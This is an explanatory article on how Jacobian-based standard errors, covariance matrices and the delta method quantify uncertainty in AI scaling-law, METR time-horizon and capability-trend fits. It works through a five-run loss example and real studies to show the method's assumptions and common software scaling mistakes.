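# Parameter uncertainty from the Jacobian in AI scaling-law and capability fits

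## Fitted curves in AI forecasting and their error bars

Curve fitting means choosing the unknown constants in a formula, called its parameters, so that the formula comes as close as possible to a set of measurements. AI researchers fit curves to the losses of training runs, to the test scores of finished models, and to the rise of those scores over the years. They then use the curves to predict results at scales and dates that nobody has measured yet. Because the measurements are noisy and often few, a fit can only estimate the parameters.

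Most fitting software prints an error bar beside each estimate, usually calculated from the Jacobian. This is a table of first derivatives that shows how much each point on the curve changes with each parameter. The calculation takes little compute and is nearly automatic, but it relies on assumptions that AI data often violate.

Developers fit such curves to small pilot runs before they allocate a larger training budget, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes. An error in one exponent can therefore lead them to spend a great deal of money on a model of the wrong size. Forecasters use the curves to estimate dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moves Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028, and one of its four reasons is a shorter doubling time for AI models' task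 lengths (4 to 4.5 months, down from 5.5).

### Three kinds of curve

A scaling law relates a model's loss to the resources that went into it. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. The most widely used version comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as the Chinchilla study after the model it introduced:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

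Here L is the loss, D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text, and N is the number of adjustable weights in the network. AI papers also call these weights parameters, but they are distinct from the parameters of the curve, which are E, A, B, α and β. E is the loss floor, which remains however large N and D become. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for having finite data. The exponents set how fast each penalty shrinks. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, quote the Chinchilla values as roughly 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, though later researchers have disputed the original estimates. At those values, a tenfold increase in network size reduces the size penalty to 46% of its previous value, and a tenfold increase in data reduces the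 data penalty to 52%.

Success-rate curves describe a single finished model. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives each of its tasks a length, the time a skilled human needs to complete it, and models the probability p that an AI model succeeds as a logistic function of the logarithm of that length:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = b (log h − log t)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon, meaning the task length at which the fitted curve passes through one half, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, with natural logarithms, the curve gives 80% success on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. A smaller b flattens the curve, which shortens the 80% horizon even if h stays the same.

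The same S-shape appears in capability indices. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fits a logistic curve for each benchmark that predicts a model's score from its index value. These curves are nearly flat close to scores of 0% and 100%, so models with a wide range of index values get almost the same score there, and the benchmark is little help in judging which model is better.

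Trend curves put the date on the horizontal axis. The simplest is a straight line in the logarithm of capability:

log C = a + g T

In the trend log C = a + gT, C is some measure of capability, T is the date, a is the starting level and g is the growth rate. C multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is log 2 divided by g. Small changes in g compound quickly. A time horizon that doubles every 5.5 months grows about 21-fold in two years, while one that doubles every 4 months grows 64-fold. The case for this shape is empirical. METR reports on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that an exponential fitted models released from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend.

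Some measures already behave like logarithms, so forecasters fit the line to their raw values. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the METR time horizon. Loss is also fitted this way. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected line segments to the losses of OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Laboratories may come to use such curves to restrain development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each laboratory promise not to cross agreed limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for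 pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's loss curve and a list of drawbacks.

### From residuals to intervals

A residual is an observed value minus the fitted curve's value at that point. Least squares chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. For a straight line, a formula gives these parameters directly. An exponent such as α makes the problem nonlinear, so software starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly until the sum stops falling. For pass-or-fail data, researchers usually use a related method, maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed passes and failures most probable. METR fits its success curves this way.

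The standard error of a parameter is the typical amount by which its estimate would vary if someone repeated the experiment many times. Covariance measures how the errors of two estimates move together. In the loss formula, a somewhat larger A combined with a somewhat larger α gives nearly the same losses over a modest range of model sizes, so an overestimate of one tends to come with an overestimate of the other. Working out how uncertain the curve is therefore requires the covariance as well as the two standard errors. Software stores both in a covariance matrix. *FitED* (2026), a paper on a curve-fitting program, explains that the square roots of the diagonal entries are the standard errors and the remaining entries are the covariances.

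A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated datasets. With plenty of data, it extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. It can describe a parameter or the height of the curve at some point. A prediction interval is for a new observation, such as the loss of the next training run, and is wider because it also includes the noise in that run. The two are easy to confuse on a chart. Zhao and Ren, for instance, draw a 90% band that widens as a forecast moves away from the pilot runs, but the band is for the average outcome and doesn't include the noise in individual runs.

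The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by drawing many new datasets from the original one with replacement, refitting the curve to each, and measuring the spread of the estimates. In a typical example, *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) resampled its training runs 1,500 times, refitted a scaling law each time and took 95% intervals from the results. It also plotted a small subset of the resampled estimates for each pair of parameters, which shows which parameters' errors are correlated.

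### Derivatives as sensitivities

The Jacobian calculation avoids that refitting by using derivatives. Each derivative measures how much the fitted value changes, per unit of one parameter, when that parameter moves slightly and the others stay fixed.

Take the loss formula without its data term, L = E + A/N^α, with α at 0.34 and an invented A of 400. For a network of a billion weights the size penalty is 0.348. Raise α to 0.35 and the penalty drops to 0.283, a fall of 0.065. The derivative with respect to α at the starting point is −7.2, which predicts a fall of 0.072 for the same nudge. The prediction is a little off because the derivative describes a straight line and the curve bends. Doing this for every parameter and every run fills in the table:

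| Size of network | Change in L per unit of E | Per unit of A | Per unit of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 1 | 0.00087 | −7.2 |
| 100 billion weights | 1 | 0.00018 | −1.8 |

That table is the Jacobian for two runs. Its entries determine how much measurement noise changes the fitted parameters. If E and A were known exactly and a measured loss was off by 0.01, the estimate of α would be off by about 0.0014 using the billion-weight run and about 0.0054 using the hundred-billion-weight run. The second error is nearly four times as large because the larger network's loss is much less sensitive to α. When several parameters are unknown, the relationship between the columns also matters. If two columns are proportional, a change in one parameter can cancel the effect of a change in the other, so the data can't determine the two separately. The formula for the covariance matrix, which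 multiplies the residual variance by the inverse of a matrix built from the Jacobian, combines all of these sensitivities.

### Four sources of error

A fitted curve can mislead because the measurements are noisy, too few, badly placed, or not independent, or because the curve has the wrong shape. The Jacobian calculation accounts for the noise, number and placement of the measurements, but it assumes that their errors are independent and that the curve has the right shape.

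The more the points scatter around the fitted curve, the larger every standard error becomes. This accounts only for vertical scatter, because ordinary least squares treats the horizontal values as exact. That is reasonable for a count of weights but much less so for human task times. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that where researchers had to guess the time, 80% of the guesses fall within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this kind of uncertainty through the whole analysis. Confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14%, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant tried, so the trend seems more robust than the individual points.

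The effect of scarce data is easiest to see when a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the test suite. After METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Its successor, Opus 4.6, soon reached the upper end of the suite again. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for that model, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR gets its intervals from a bootstrap, but intervals computed from the Jacobian would also be wide, because a few tasks near the horizon constrain h only weakly.

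Poorly placed training runs can widen the error bars as much as having too few runs. Kricheli and colleagues examined the common practice of training every model in a study on the same number of tokens per weight. Model size and data then grow in proportion, so the two penalties in the loss formula shrink together, and if α and β are close, the confidence intervals on A and B widen by orders of magnitude. The problem is visible in the Jacobian, where the columns for A and B become nearly proportional. A study also needs more runs than fitted parameters. When the two numbers are equal, the curve can usually pass through every point, leaving no residuals from which to estimate the noise.

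Dependence is harder to spot because the calculation treats each measurement as independent and the printed output gives no sign of a problem. METR reports that on tasks taking humans 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Six fair coin tosses come up all heads only once in 64 tries, so repeated attempts at one task are far from independent, and six of them carry much less information than attempts at six different tasks. A standard error that treats them as independent is too small. Trend lines may have a similar problem, because successive models from one company share its methods and probably its luck. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argues that the speed-up in the best Epoch index scores during 2024 was really a speed-up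 at OpenAI, whose models then made up most of the frontier.

If a fitted curve has the wrong shape, its estimates can be wrong even when their standard errors are small. METR's logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR altered the record of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned a different part of the shape, the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They fitted a flexible curve for that relation to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute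 horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten.

For trends over time, the choice of curve can affect a forecast more than all the uncertainty that the standard errors measure. A LessWrong analysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, if growth is exponential, but the same data can't settle which growth curve is right. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, count this among the large weaknesses of forecasts built on time horizons, because people disagree strongly about how far growth will outpace an exponential, and the resulting dates can differ vastly. The same group's later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison. It extrapolated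 one trend to the arrival of an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers and got July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for parameter uncertainty. The group's other simple models, which extrapolate different quantities, gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028.

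## Computing standard errors from first derivatives

The standard errors of a least-squares fit to a straight line have an exact formula. The Jacobian method applies that formula to a curve by replacing the curve, near the best fit, with a linear approximation built from its first derivatives with respect to its parameters. *Model-Based Fast Calibration for a Nitrogen Vacancy Center QPU* (2026) fits a simulation to measurements from a quantum processor, then computes standard errors this way with only one more pass of automatic differentiation.

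### From a curve to a linear regression

Suppose there are n observations and p parameters. Let y be the list of observed values, θ the list of parameters, and f(θ) the list of values that the curve gives at the same points. The residuals are r = y − f(θ), and the sum of their squares is

S(θ) = r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²

Call the best-fitting parameters θ̂ and move them by a small amount δ. To a first approximation, the fitted values become

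f(θ̂ + δ) ≈ f(θ̂) + Jδ

Here Jδ multiplies each parameter's shift by that parameter's column of the Jacobian and adds up the results. The curve is now linear in δ, and J does the job that the table of explanatory variables does in a linear regression. Gavin (2024), in *The Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm for nonlinear least squares curve-fitting problems*, substitutes this approximation into the sum of squares and sets its derivative to zero, which gives the normal equations:

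(J'J) δ = J'r

J' is the transpose of J, the same table with rows and columns swapped. J'J is a square table with one row and one column per parameter. Each entry is the product of two columns of J, summed over the observations.

The normal equations also show how noise gets into the estimates. Assume that the observations come from the curve at some true parameter values θ*, plus noise ε. Then the error in the estimates is approximately

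θ̂ − θ* ≈ (J'J)⁻¹ J'ε

Each parameter's error is a weighted sum of the noise in all the observations, with weights that depend only on J. If the noise values are independent and share one variance σ², their covariance matrix is σ²I, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The usual rule for the covariance of weighted sums then gives

Cov(θ̂) ≈ (J'J)⁻¹ J' (σ²I) J (J'J)⁻¹ = σ² (J'J)⁻¹

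Kricheli and colleagues prove that this result is exact for a curve that is linear in its parameters. The Chinchilla formula is linear if the exponents α and β are fixed in advance and only E, A and B are fitted. If the exponents are fitted too, the result is an approximation that improves with more data. Strictly, J should be evaluated at the true parameters, but these are unknown, so software uses the fitted ones.

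The noise variance is usually unknown too, and the residuals supply an estimate:

s² = S(θ̂) / (n − p)

The divisor n − p is called the degrees of freedom. It is smaller than n because fitting p constants pulls the curve towards the data, which leaves the residuals smaller on average than the noise. Replacing σ² with s² gives the covariance matrix s²(J'J)⁻¹, and the square roots of its diagonal entries are the standard errors.

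### An example with five training runs

Suppose a laboratory trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. Let x be compute in units of the smallest run, and let the loss follow L = E + A x^−α with E = 2, A = 1 and α = 0.301. With that exponent, each tenfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss above the floor. Suppose also that the laboratory knows from repeated runs that the noise in each loss has a standard deviation of 0.01. The derivatives with respect to E, A and α are 1, x^−α and −A x^−α ln x, so the last three columns of this table are the Jacobian:

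| Compute x | Loss L | Per unit of E | Per unit of A | Per unit of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.151 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.25 | −1.151 |
| 1,000 | 2.125 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.863 |
| 10,000 | 2.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 | −0.576 |

The smallest run contains no direct information about α, because 1 raised to any power is 1. Multiplying the columns together and adding over the five runs gives J'J:

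| J'J | E | A | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5 | 1.938 | −3.742 |
| A | 1.938 | 1.332 | −1.007 |
| α | −3.742 | −1.007 | 3.728 |

Its inverse is:

| (J'J)⁻¹ | E | A | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2.301 | −2.011 | 1.766 |
| A | −2.011 | 2.701 | −1.288 |
| α | 1.766 | −1.288 | 1.692 |

Multiplying the inverse by the noise variance, 0.0001, gives the covariance matrix. The standard errors are 0.0152 for E, 0.0164 for A and 0.0130 for α. All three are larger than the noise standard deviation of a single run, 0.01, even though the fit used five runs.

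The off-diagonal entries explain why. Dividing the E–α entry by the square root of the product of the two variances gives a correlation of +0.89. A curve that falls faster must level off at a higher floor to pass through the same points, so an overestimate of α usually comes with an overestimate of E. This correlation matters a great deal when someone extrapolates the curve. The correlation is −0.81 between E and A and −0.60 between A and α.

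Adding runs of the same kind shrinks these standard errors slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. The laboratory would have to train each of the five models four times instead of once to halve the standard error of α to 0.0065.

### The term that the formula leaves out

There is another way to reach the same formula, through the shape of the sum of squares around its minimum. If S rises steeply when a parameter moves, the data determine that parameter well. If S is nearly flat, they don't. The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, measures this curvature. For half the sum of squares it is

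H = J'J + Q

where Q adds up each residual multiplied by the matrix of its own second derivatives. The Jacobian method drops Q. The documentation of NAG, a commercial library of numerical routines, lists this step as an assumption of its covariance function.

Kricheli and colleagues say dropping Q is justified when the residuals are small or the curve is approximately linear in its parameters. Scaling laws partly meet the linearity condition because the loss is linear in A and B. The block of Q that involves only A and B is therefore zero, however large the residuals are, but Q can matter in the entries that involve the exponents.

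In the five-run example, the only nonzero entry of Q at the best fit is the one for α with itself. The entry for A with α is zero because it is proportional to the sum that the fit sets to zero. With noise of 0.01, the α entry typically has a size of about 0.01. The corresponding entry of J'J is 3.728, but allowing for the uncertainty in E and A reduces this to 1/1.692, or about 0.59, which is the fairer comparison. Including Q would therefore change the standard error of α by about 1%, or nearer 10% with ten times the noise.

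When the curve has the right shape, positive and negative residuals largely cancel in Q, so Q shrinks relative to J'J as more runs are added. A large Q can be a sign of a poor formula, because the residuals from a wrong curve form a pattern and need not cancel.

Some programs keep the second-derivative term. SAS's *Covariance Matrix of Parameter Estimates*, part of the manual for a commercial statistics package, gives the covariance as the residual variance times (J'J)⁻¹ for the gradient, Marquardt and Gauss fitting methods, and times H⁻¹ for Newton's method. Two people who fit the same curve to the same data can therefore get the same estimates but slightly different standard errors.

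### Assumptions behind the formula

Each step of the derivation needs something to be true of the data or the fit:

| Assumption | Where it enters | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The curve has the right shape | The data equal f(θ*) plus noise that averages zero | The estimates are biased, and s² mixes misfit with noise |
| The errors are independent | The off-diagonal entries of σ²I are zero | The standard errors are usually too small |
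| The errors have equal variance | The diagonal entries of σ²I are the same | The standard errors can be too small or too large |
| The curve is nearly linear over the range of the parameter errors | f(θ̂ + δ) ≈ f(θ̂) + Jδ | The true uncertainty may be lopsided or wider |
| The fit has reached a minimum inside the allowed range | The normal equations set the slope of S to zero | A parameter stuck at a limit looks as if it were known exactly |
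| There are enough data | s² stands in for σ², and the linear approximation has to hold | The standard errors are themselves erratic |

The covariance formula doesn't require normally distributed noise, but turning a standard error into a 95% interval requires either normal noise or enough observations for the parameter estimates to be approximately normal.

Scaling-law fits often place limits on the parameters, because a negative loss floor makes no sense. When a fit ends on such a limit, SAS treats the limit as an equation that the parameter must satisfy, which amounts to holding E fixed if the limit applies to E alone. If the five-run fit had stopped at a lower limit of 2 for E, the reported standard error of α would have been 0.0058 instead of 0.0130, even though the laboratory had learned nothing new about the floor.

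Fitting three parameters to five runs also leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. If the errors are normal, there is a 22% chance that the estimate s is less than half the true noise standard deviation, which makes every standard error too small by the same factor. In the example, the laboratory avoided this problem by measuring the noise separately, and repeating a few low-compute runs is a good way to do that.

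### Unequal errors and pass-or-fail data

When some observations are noisier than others, the remedy is to divide each residual, and the matching row of J, by that observation's own standard deviation σᵢ. All the scaled errors then have a variance of 1 and the derivation goes through as before. The result is

Cov(θ̂) ≈ (J'WJ)⁻¹

where W is a matrix with the weights 1/σᵢ² on its diagonal. No s² appears in front, because W already contains the size of the noise. A check on the supplied σᵢ is the reduced chi-square, which is the sum of the squared scaled residuals divided by n − p. Gavin reads a value near 1 as a fit whose errors match the measurement noise, and a value far above 1 as a poor fit. It could equally mean that someone set the σᵢ too low.

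Gavin also warns that an analysis that assumes equal errors will be incorrect if the largest standard deviation is more than ten times the smallest. The five-run example suggests that much smaller differences can matter. If the largest run has noise of 0.03 and the other four have noise of 0.01, an unweighted fit that assumes 0.01 for every run still gives a standard error of 0.0130 for α, but the true standard error of that estimate is 0.0240. The gap is so large because the estimate of the floor depends mostly on the largest run. A properly weighted fit lowers the standard error to 0.0168 and reports it correctly.

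The same method works for pass-or-fail data, with a pass scored as 1 and a fail as 0. If the probability of a pass is p, the variance of one attempt is p(1 − p), so its weight is 1/(p(1 − p)), and J holds the derivatives of p. The matrix J'WJ is then the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the observed results peaks at the best-fitting parameters. Its inverse approximates the covariance matrix of the maximum-likelihood parameter estimates. Because p determines the variance, there is no separate noise level to estimate.

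For METR's success curve, if the slope b is known, one attempt at a task gives information b² p(1 − p) about log h, where h is the time horizon and p is the probability that the model passes the task. With b = 1, that is 0.25 for a task at the horizon, where the model passes half the time, but only 0.0099 for a task that it passes 99% of the time. It therefore takes about 25 attempts at the easier task to match one at the horizon. A hundred independent attempts at tasks right at the horizon would give a total information of 25 and a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2 in log h. The 95% interval for h would run from about two-thirds of the estimate to one and a half times it. A test suite also needs tasks of other lengths to estimate b.

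### Scale factors in software

The matrix (J'J)⁻¹ is easy to compute correctly. Most mistakes in practice are in the number that multiplies it, and they change every standard error in the fit by the same factor.

The most common mistake is to supply a known noise level without realizing that the software ignores its absolute size. The function curve_fit, in the Python library SciPy, accepts a standard deviation for each observation, but by default it uses only their relative sizes and rescales the covariance matrix to match the scatter of the residuals. If the laboratory in the example passes in its known noise of 0.01, and the five residuals happen to give an s of 0.005, curve_fit gives a standard error of 0.0065 for α instead of 0.0130. Setting the option absolute_sigma to True keeps the supplied values. In the mailing-list thread *Unexpected covariance matrix from scipy.optimize.curve_fit*,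 a user asked why the parameter errors didn't grow when the errors on the data did. symfit's *On Standard Deviations* explains that symfit, another Python package, treats the supplied values as real measurement errors by default, while Mathematica treats them as relative weights. It is better to keep the supplied values if they come from real measurements of the noise, and to rescale if they are rough guesses.

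The opposite mistake is to leave out the noise variance. In *incorrect variance in optimize.curvefit and leastsq*, josef.pktd (2009) pointed out that curve_fit, then new, returned a matrix that still had to be scaled by the residual variance. After scaling, the standard errors for a test problem matched the certified values from NIST, the US standards institute, to about one part in a million. SciPy has since added the scaling to curve_fit.

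The correct scaling of the standard errors depends on how the objective is defined. SciPy's *least_squares* minimizes half the sum of squares, so treating its reported cost as the whole sum halves s² and makes the standard errors 29% too small. If a general-purpose optimizer minimizes the full sum S, the second-derivative matrix is approximately 2J'J, and its inverse must be doubled before it is multiplied by s². Omitting the doubling also makes the standard errors 29% too small. Machine-learning code often minimizes the mean of the squares instead, so the matrix is approximately 2J'J/n. Multiplying its inverse by s² without also multiplying by 2/n makes the standard errors 58% too large for five runs.

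*Example 5.5* (SAS Institute, 1999) estimates the mean of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 with three programs, which give three different standard errors. The first uses a variance divisor of n − 1 and gives the usual standard error, 1.0. The second uses maximum likelihood, which divides by n, and gives 0.894. The third enters half the squared residuals as a general function to minimize and gives 0.5, although the accompanying text describes its results as the same as the first program's. The third result is too small because the printed variance multiplies the inverse curvature, 1/5, by 5/4 instead of the residual variance, 5. Testing a program on data with a known answer takes a minute and catches most scale errors.

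If the noise is known, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, a multiplier taken from the normal distribution. If s² is an estimate, the multiplier comes from the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s. The choice makes no practical difference with many degrees of freedom. Gavin's plotting code uses 1.96, and his examples have 100 measurements and four parameters, for which the t multiplier is 1.98. With two degrees of freedom, as in the five-run example, the t multiplier is 4.30. The interval for α in that example extends 0.025 each way if the noise is known to be 0.01, and 0.056 if that value is estimated from the residuals.

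### Intervals for a single parameter

Bozorgkhoo and Molybog (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)*, apply the method to a fit with only one unknown. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next several tokens and a large target model checks all the guesses in parallel, which speeds up the output of text. The gain depends on the acceptance rate a, the average probability that the target model accepts a guessed token. If the draft model guesses g tokens at a time, theory predicts that the average yield per check is

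(1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

For each pair of models, the two researchers measured the yield at nine values of g and fitted a by least squares. To get the standard error, they divided the residual sum of squares by eight (nine observations minus one parameter), multiplied by (J'J)⁻¹ and took the square root. They extended the interval 1.96 standard errors each way. For an OPT target model with 13 billion weights and an OPT draft model with 125 million, the estimate of a was 0.5959 ± 0.0018. Across all 130 pairs, the margins ranged from 0.0011 to 0.0022.

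With eight degrees of freedom the t multiplier is 2.31, so these intervals should be about 18% wider. This correction matters less than what the intervals leave out. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog note that the intervals cover randomness in the evaluation but not in training, so they don't measure how a would change if someone retrained the same two models. They also don't measure how well a scaling law predicts a for a new pair. When the researchers fitted a plane that predicts a from the two models' perplexities (a measure of how badly each predicts text), the typical residual was 0.036, about 20 times the margin on a single estimate.

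With one parameter, J has a single column and J'J is a single number, the sum of the squared derivatives, so there is no matrix to invert. If the nine values of g were 1 to 9, that sum would be about 185 at a = 0.6, and the standard error would be s/13.6. No second parameter can change to offset a change in a, so the calculation fails only if the curve barely responds to a at any of the measured points, which would be obvious from the derivatives. In the five-run example, the standard error of α would be 0.01/√3.728 = 0.0052 if E and A were known. Estimating E and A from the same runs makes it two and a half times as large.

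## From parameter errors to the error of a forecast

People usually fit a curve to predict something, such as the loss of a larger run, the compute needed to reach a target, or the date when a trend crosses a threshold. These predictions are functions of the fitted parameters, so errors in the parameters carry over to them. The delta method estimates the size of the resulting error, using the same linear approximation that produced the parameters' standard errors.

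Let h(θ) be the forecast and let g be the list of its first derivatives with respect to the parameters. A small error in the parameters shifts the forecast by about g'(θ̂ − θ*), which gives

Var(h) ≈ g' Cov(θ̂) g

With two parameters, this expands to

Var(h) ≈ g₁² Var₁ + g₂² Var₂ + 2 g₁g₂ Cov₁₂

If the forecast is the height of the curve at a new point, g is the row that the Jacobian would have for a run at that point. The square root of g' Cov g is the standard error of the curve there, which gives a confidence interval. A prediction interval for a single new run uses the variance g' Cov g + σ². This assumes that the large run will be as noisy as the small ones, which is hard to check without training it more than once.

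### Keeping the covariances

The last term of the expansion is easy to omit because papers often list standard errors without the covariance matrix. In the five-run example, the standard error of the curve at 100 units of compute is 0.0062. Someone who had only the three standard errors and assumed the parameter errors were independent would get 0.0217, 3.5 times the correct value. The difference comes mostly from the positive correlation between α and the floor E, whose errors nearly cancel in the middle of the data.

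Dropping the covariances can also make an error bar too small, if the errors reinforce each other in the quantity of interest. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts a data exponent as γ/(2β), where γ and β are exponents that describe the statistics of text, and propagates their errors with no covariance term. This is correct if the errors in γ and β are uncorrelated. The resulting error bar is too large if they are positively correlated and too small if they are negatively correlated.

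### Extrapolating the five training runs

The five runs stop at 10⁴ units of compute. Up to that point and beyond it, the delta method gives these standard errors for the curve and for one new run:

| Compute | Fitted loss | Loss above the floor | Standard error of the curve | Standard error for a new run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 2.250 | 0.250 | 0.0062 | 0.0118 |
| 10⁴ | 2.063 | 0.063 | 0.0082 | 0.0130 |
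| 10⁵ | 2.031 | 0.031 | 0.0107 | 0.0147 |
| 10⁷ | 2.008 | 0.008 | 0.0136 | 0.0169 |
| 10¹⁰ | 2.001 | 0.001 | 0.0149 | 0.0179 |

At 10⁷ units the forecast is 2.008, of which only 0.008 is reducible loss, and its standard error is 0.014. That error is about 0.7% of the loss but larger than the remaining reducible loss, so the forecast gives almost no information about how close the model will be to the floor, E. Further out, the standard error levels off at 0.0152, the standard error of E, because a distant forecast is almost entirely an estimate of E.

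Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, saw this happen with real models. They fitted several scaling laws to independent samples, each of 128 runs at four sizes between 4 million and 34 million weights. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away, because the estimates of the floor varied widely. This can affect the choice between designs. They also compared two placements of the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. The "post-norm" placement appeared to overtake "pre-norm" beyond the sizes they had tested when each design had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both shared one. They preferred pre-norm, partly because the comparison is more reliable near the data.

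The delta method also shows which runs affect a forecast most. To a first approximation, an error in any run's measured loss changes the forecast at 10⁷ by a fixed multiple of that error. From the smallest run to the largest, the multiples are 0.23, −0.63, −0.17, 0.50 and 1.06. If the largest run's measured loss is 0.01 too high, the forecast rises by 0.0106. Lourie and colleagues derive the multiples for a straight line fitted to the logarithms, which applies when the floor is known. For five evenly spaced scales and a forecast three steps beyond the last, they are −0.8, −0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. The largest run has the most influence in both cases.

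These calculations need only the derivatives and the noise level, so a laboratory can do them before starting more runs. One more run at 10⁴ units would cut the forecast's standard error at 10⁷ from 0.0136 to 0.0109. One at 10⁵ units would cut it to 0.0094, but ten more runs at 10⁴ would use the same compute and cut it to 0.0064. The ten runs are the better choice only if the formula is right, because they don't test whether the curve keeps its shape beyond 10⁴.

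### A test on language-vision models

Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, used the delta method to compare two ways of training models on images and text. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and MaMMUT also learns to write the captions. The measure was the error rate at sorting the photographs of ImageNet, a standard benchmark, into 1,000 classes without any training on that particular task. For each method they fitted

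error rate = A (C + B)^−α + E

where C is training compute and B keeps the error rate finite when compute is close to zero. They computed the Jacobian at the extrapolated points, combined it with the covariance matrix and used a t multiplier. They didn't add a noise term, so the results are confidence intervals for the curve.

To check the fits, they left out the models with the most compute and predicted them from the rest. They did this with two cutoffs, 2.5 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations). These are the measured accuracies and the 95% intervals, in per cent:

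| Held-out model | Measured | Interval, lower cutoff | Interval, higher cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/16 | 76.1 | 73.8–75.5 | in the fit |
| CLIP L/14 | 76.6 | 74.4–76.2 | 75.1–76.6 |
| CLIP H/14 | 78.4 | 76.1–78.4 | 77.0–78.9 |
| MaMMUT L/14, 1.28 billion samples | 74.9 | 73.7–74.8 | in the fit |
| MaMMUT L/14, 3.07 billion samples | 78.4 | 76.5–78.1 | 77.1–78.3 |
| MaMMUT H/14 | 79.4 | 78.7–80.7 | 79.3–80.9 |

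The forecasts were good, with typical errors of about one percentage point or less, but their intervals were too narrow. With the lower cutoff, only two of the six intervals contain the measured value, and with the higher cutoff three of the four do, even counting the two values that fall exactly on a limit. The missing noise term may explain all the misses. If individual models scatter around the curve by a little over half a percentage point, prediction intervals would have contained all ten values. The ten comparisons also provide less evidence than ten independent ones would, because forecasts from the same fit share its errors. Removing E from the formula made the intervals even narrower, and none of them contained the measured value, because the delta method assumes that the formula has the right shape.

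The longer extrapolations gave a mixed result. For a CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion samples, the fit predicted 79.6% (78.8 to 80.4), and an earlier study had measured 79.2%. For a MaMMUT model trained on as many samples, the fit predicted 82.0% (81.5 to 82.6), but the model reached 80.3%. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the shortfall to repeated data. The training set had only 1.4 billion samples, so the model went through it about nine times, whereas the runs used for the fits made fewer than three passes. This explanation is plausible, but the CLIP model repeated its data just as often and its result still fell inside the predicted interval.

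*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) also uses this method, applying it to the best model size and dataset size for a given compute budget, and reports wide intervals for both architectures it compares.

### The compute needed for a target

Planners often ask the question the other way round: how much compute will it take to reach a given loss? Solving the five-run curve for compute gives

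log₁₀ x = log₁₀(A / (L − E)) / α

Reaching a target loss of 2.02 takes about 10^5.64 units of compute, with a delta-method standard error of 0.86 orders of magnitude. Dividing the standard error of the curve at that point, 0.0120, by the slope of the curve, 0.0139 per tenfold increase in compute, is a quick way to get the same standard error. The curve is so flat there that a small error in loss becomes a very large error in compute.

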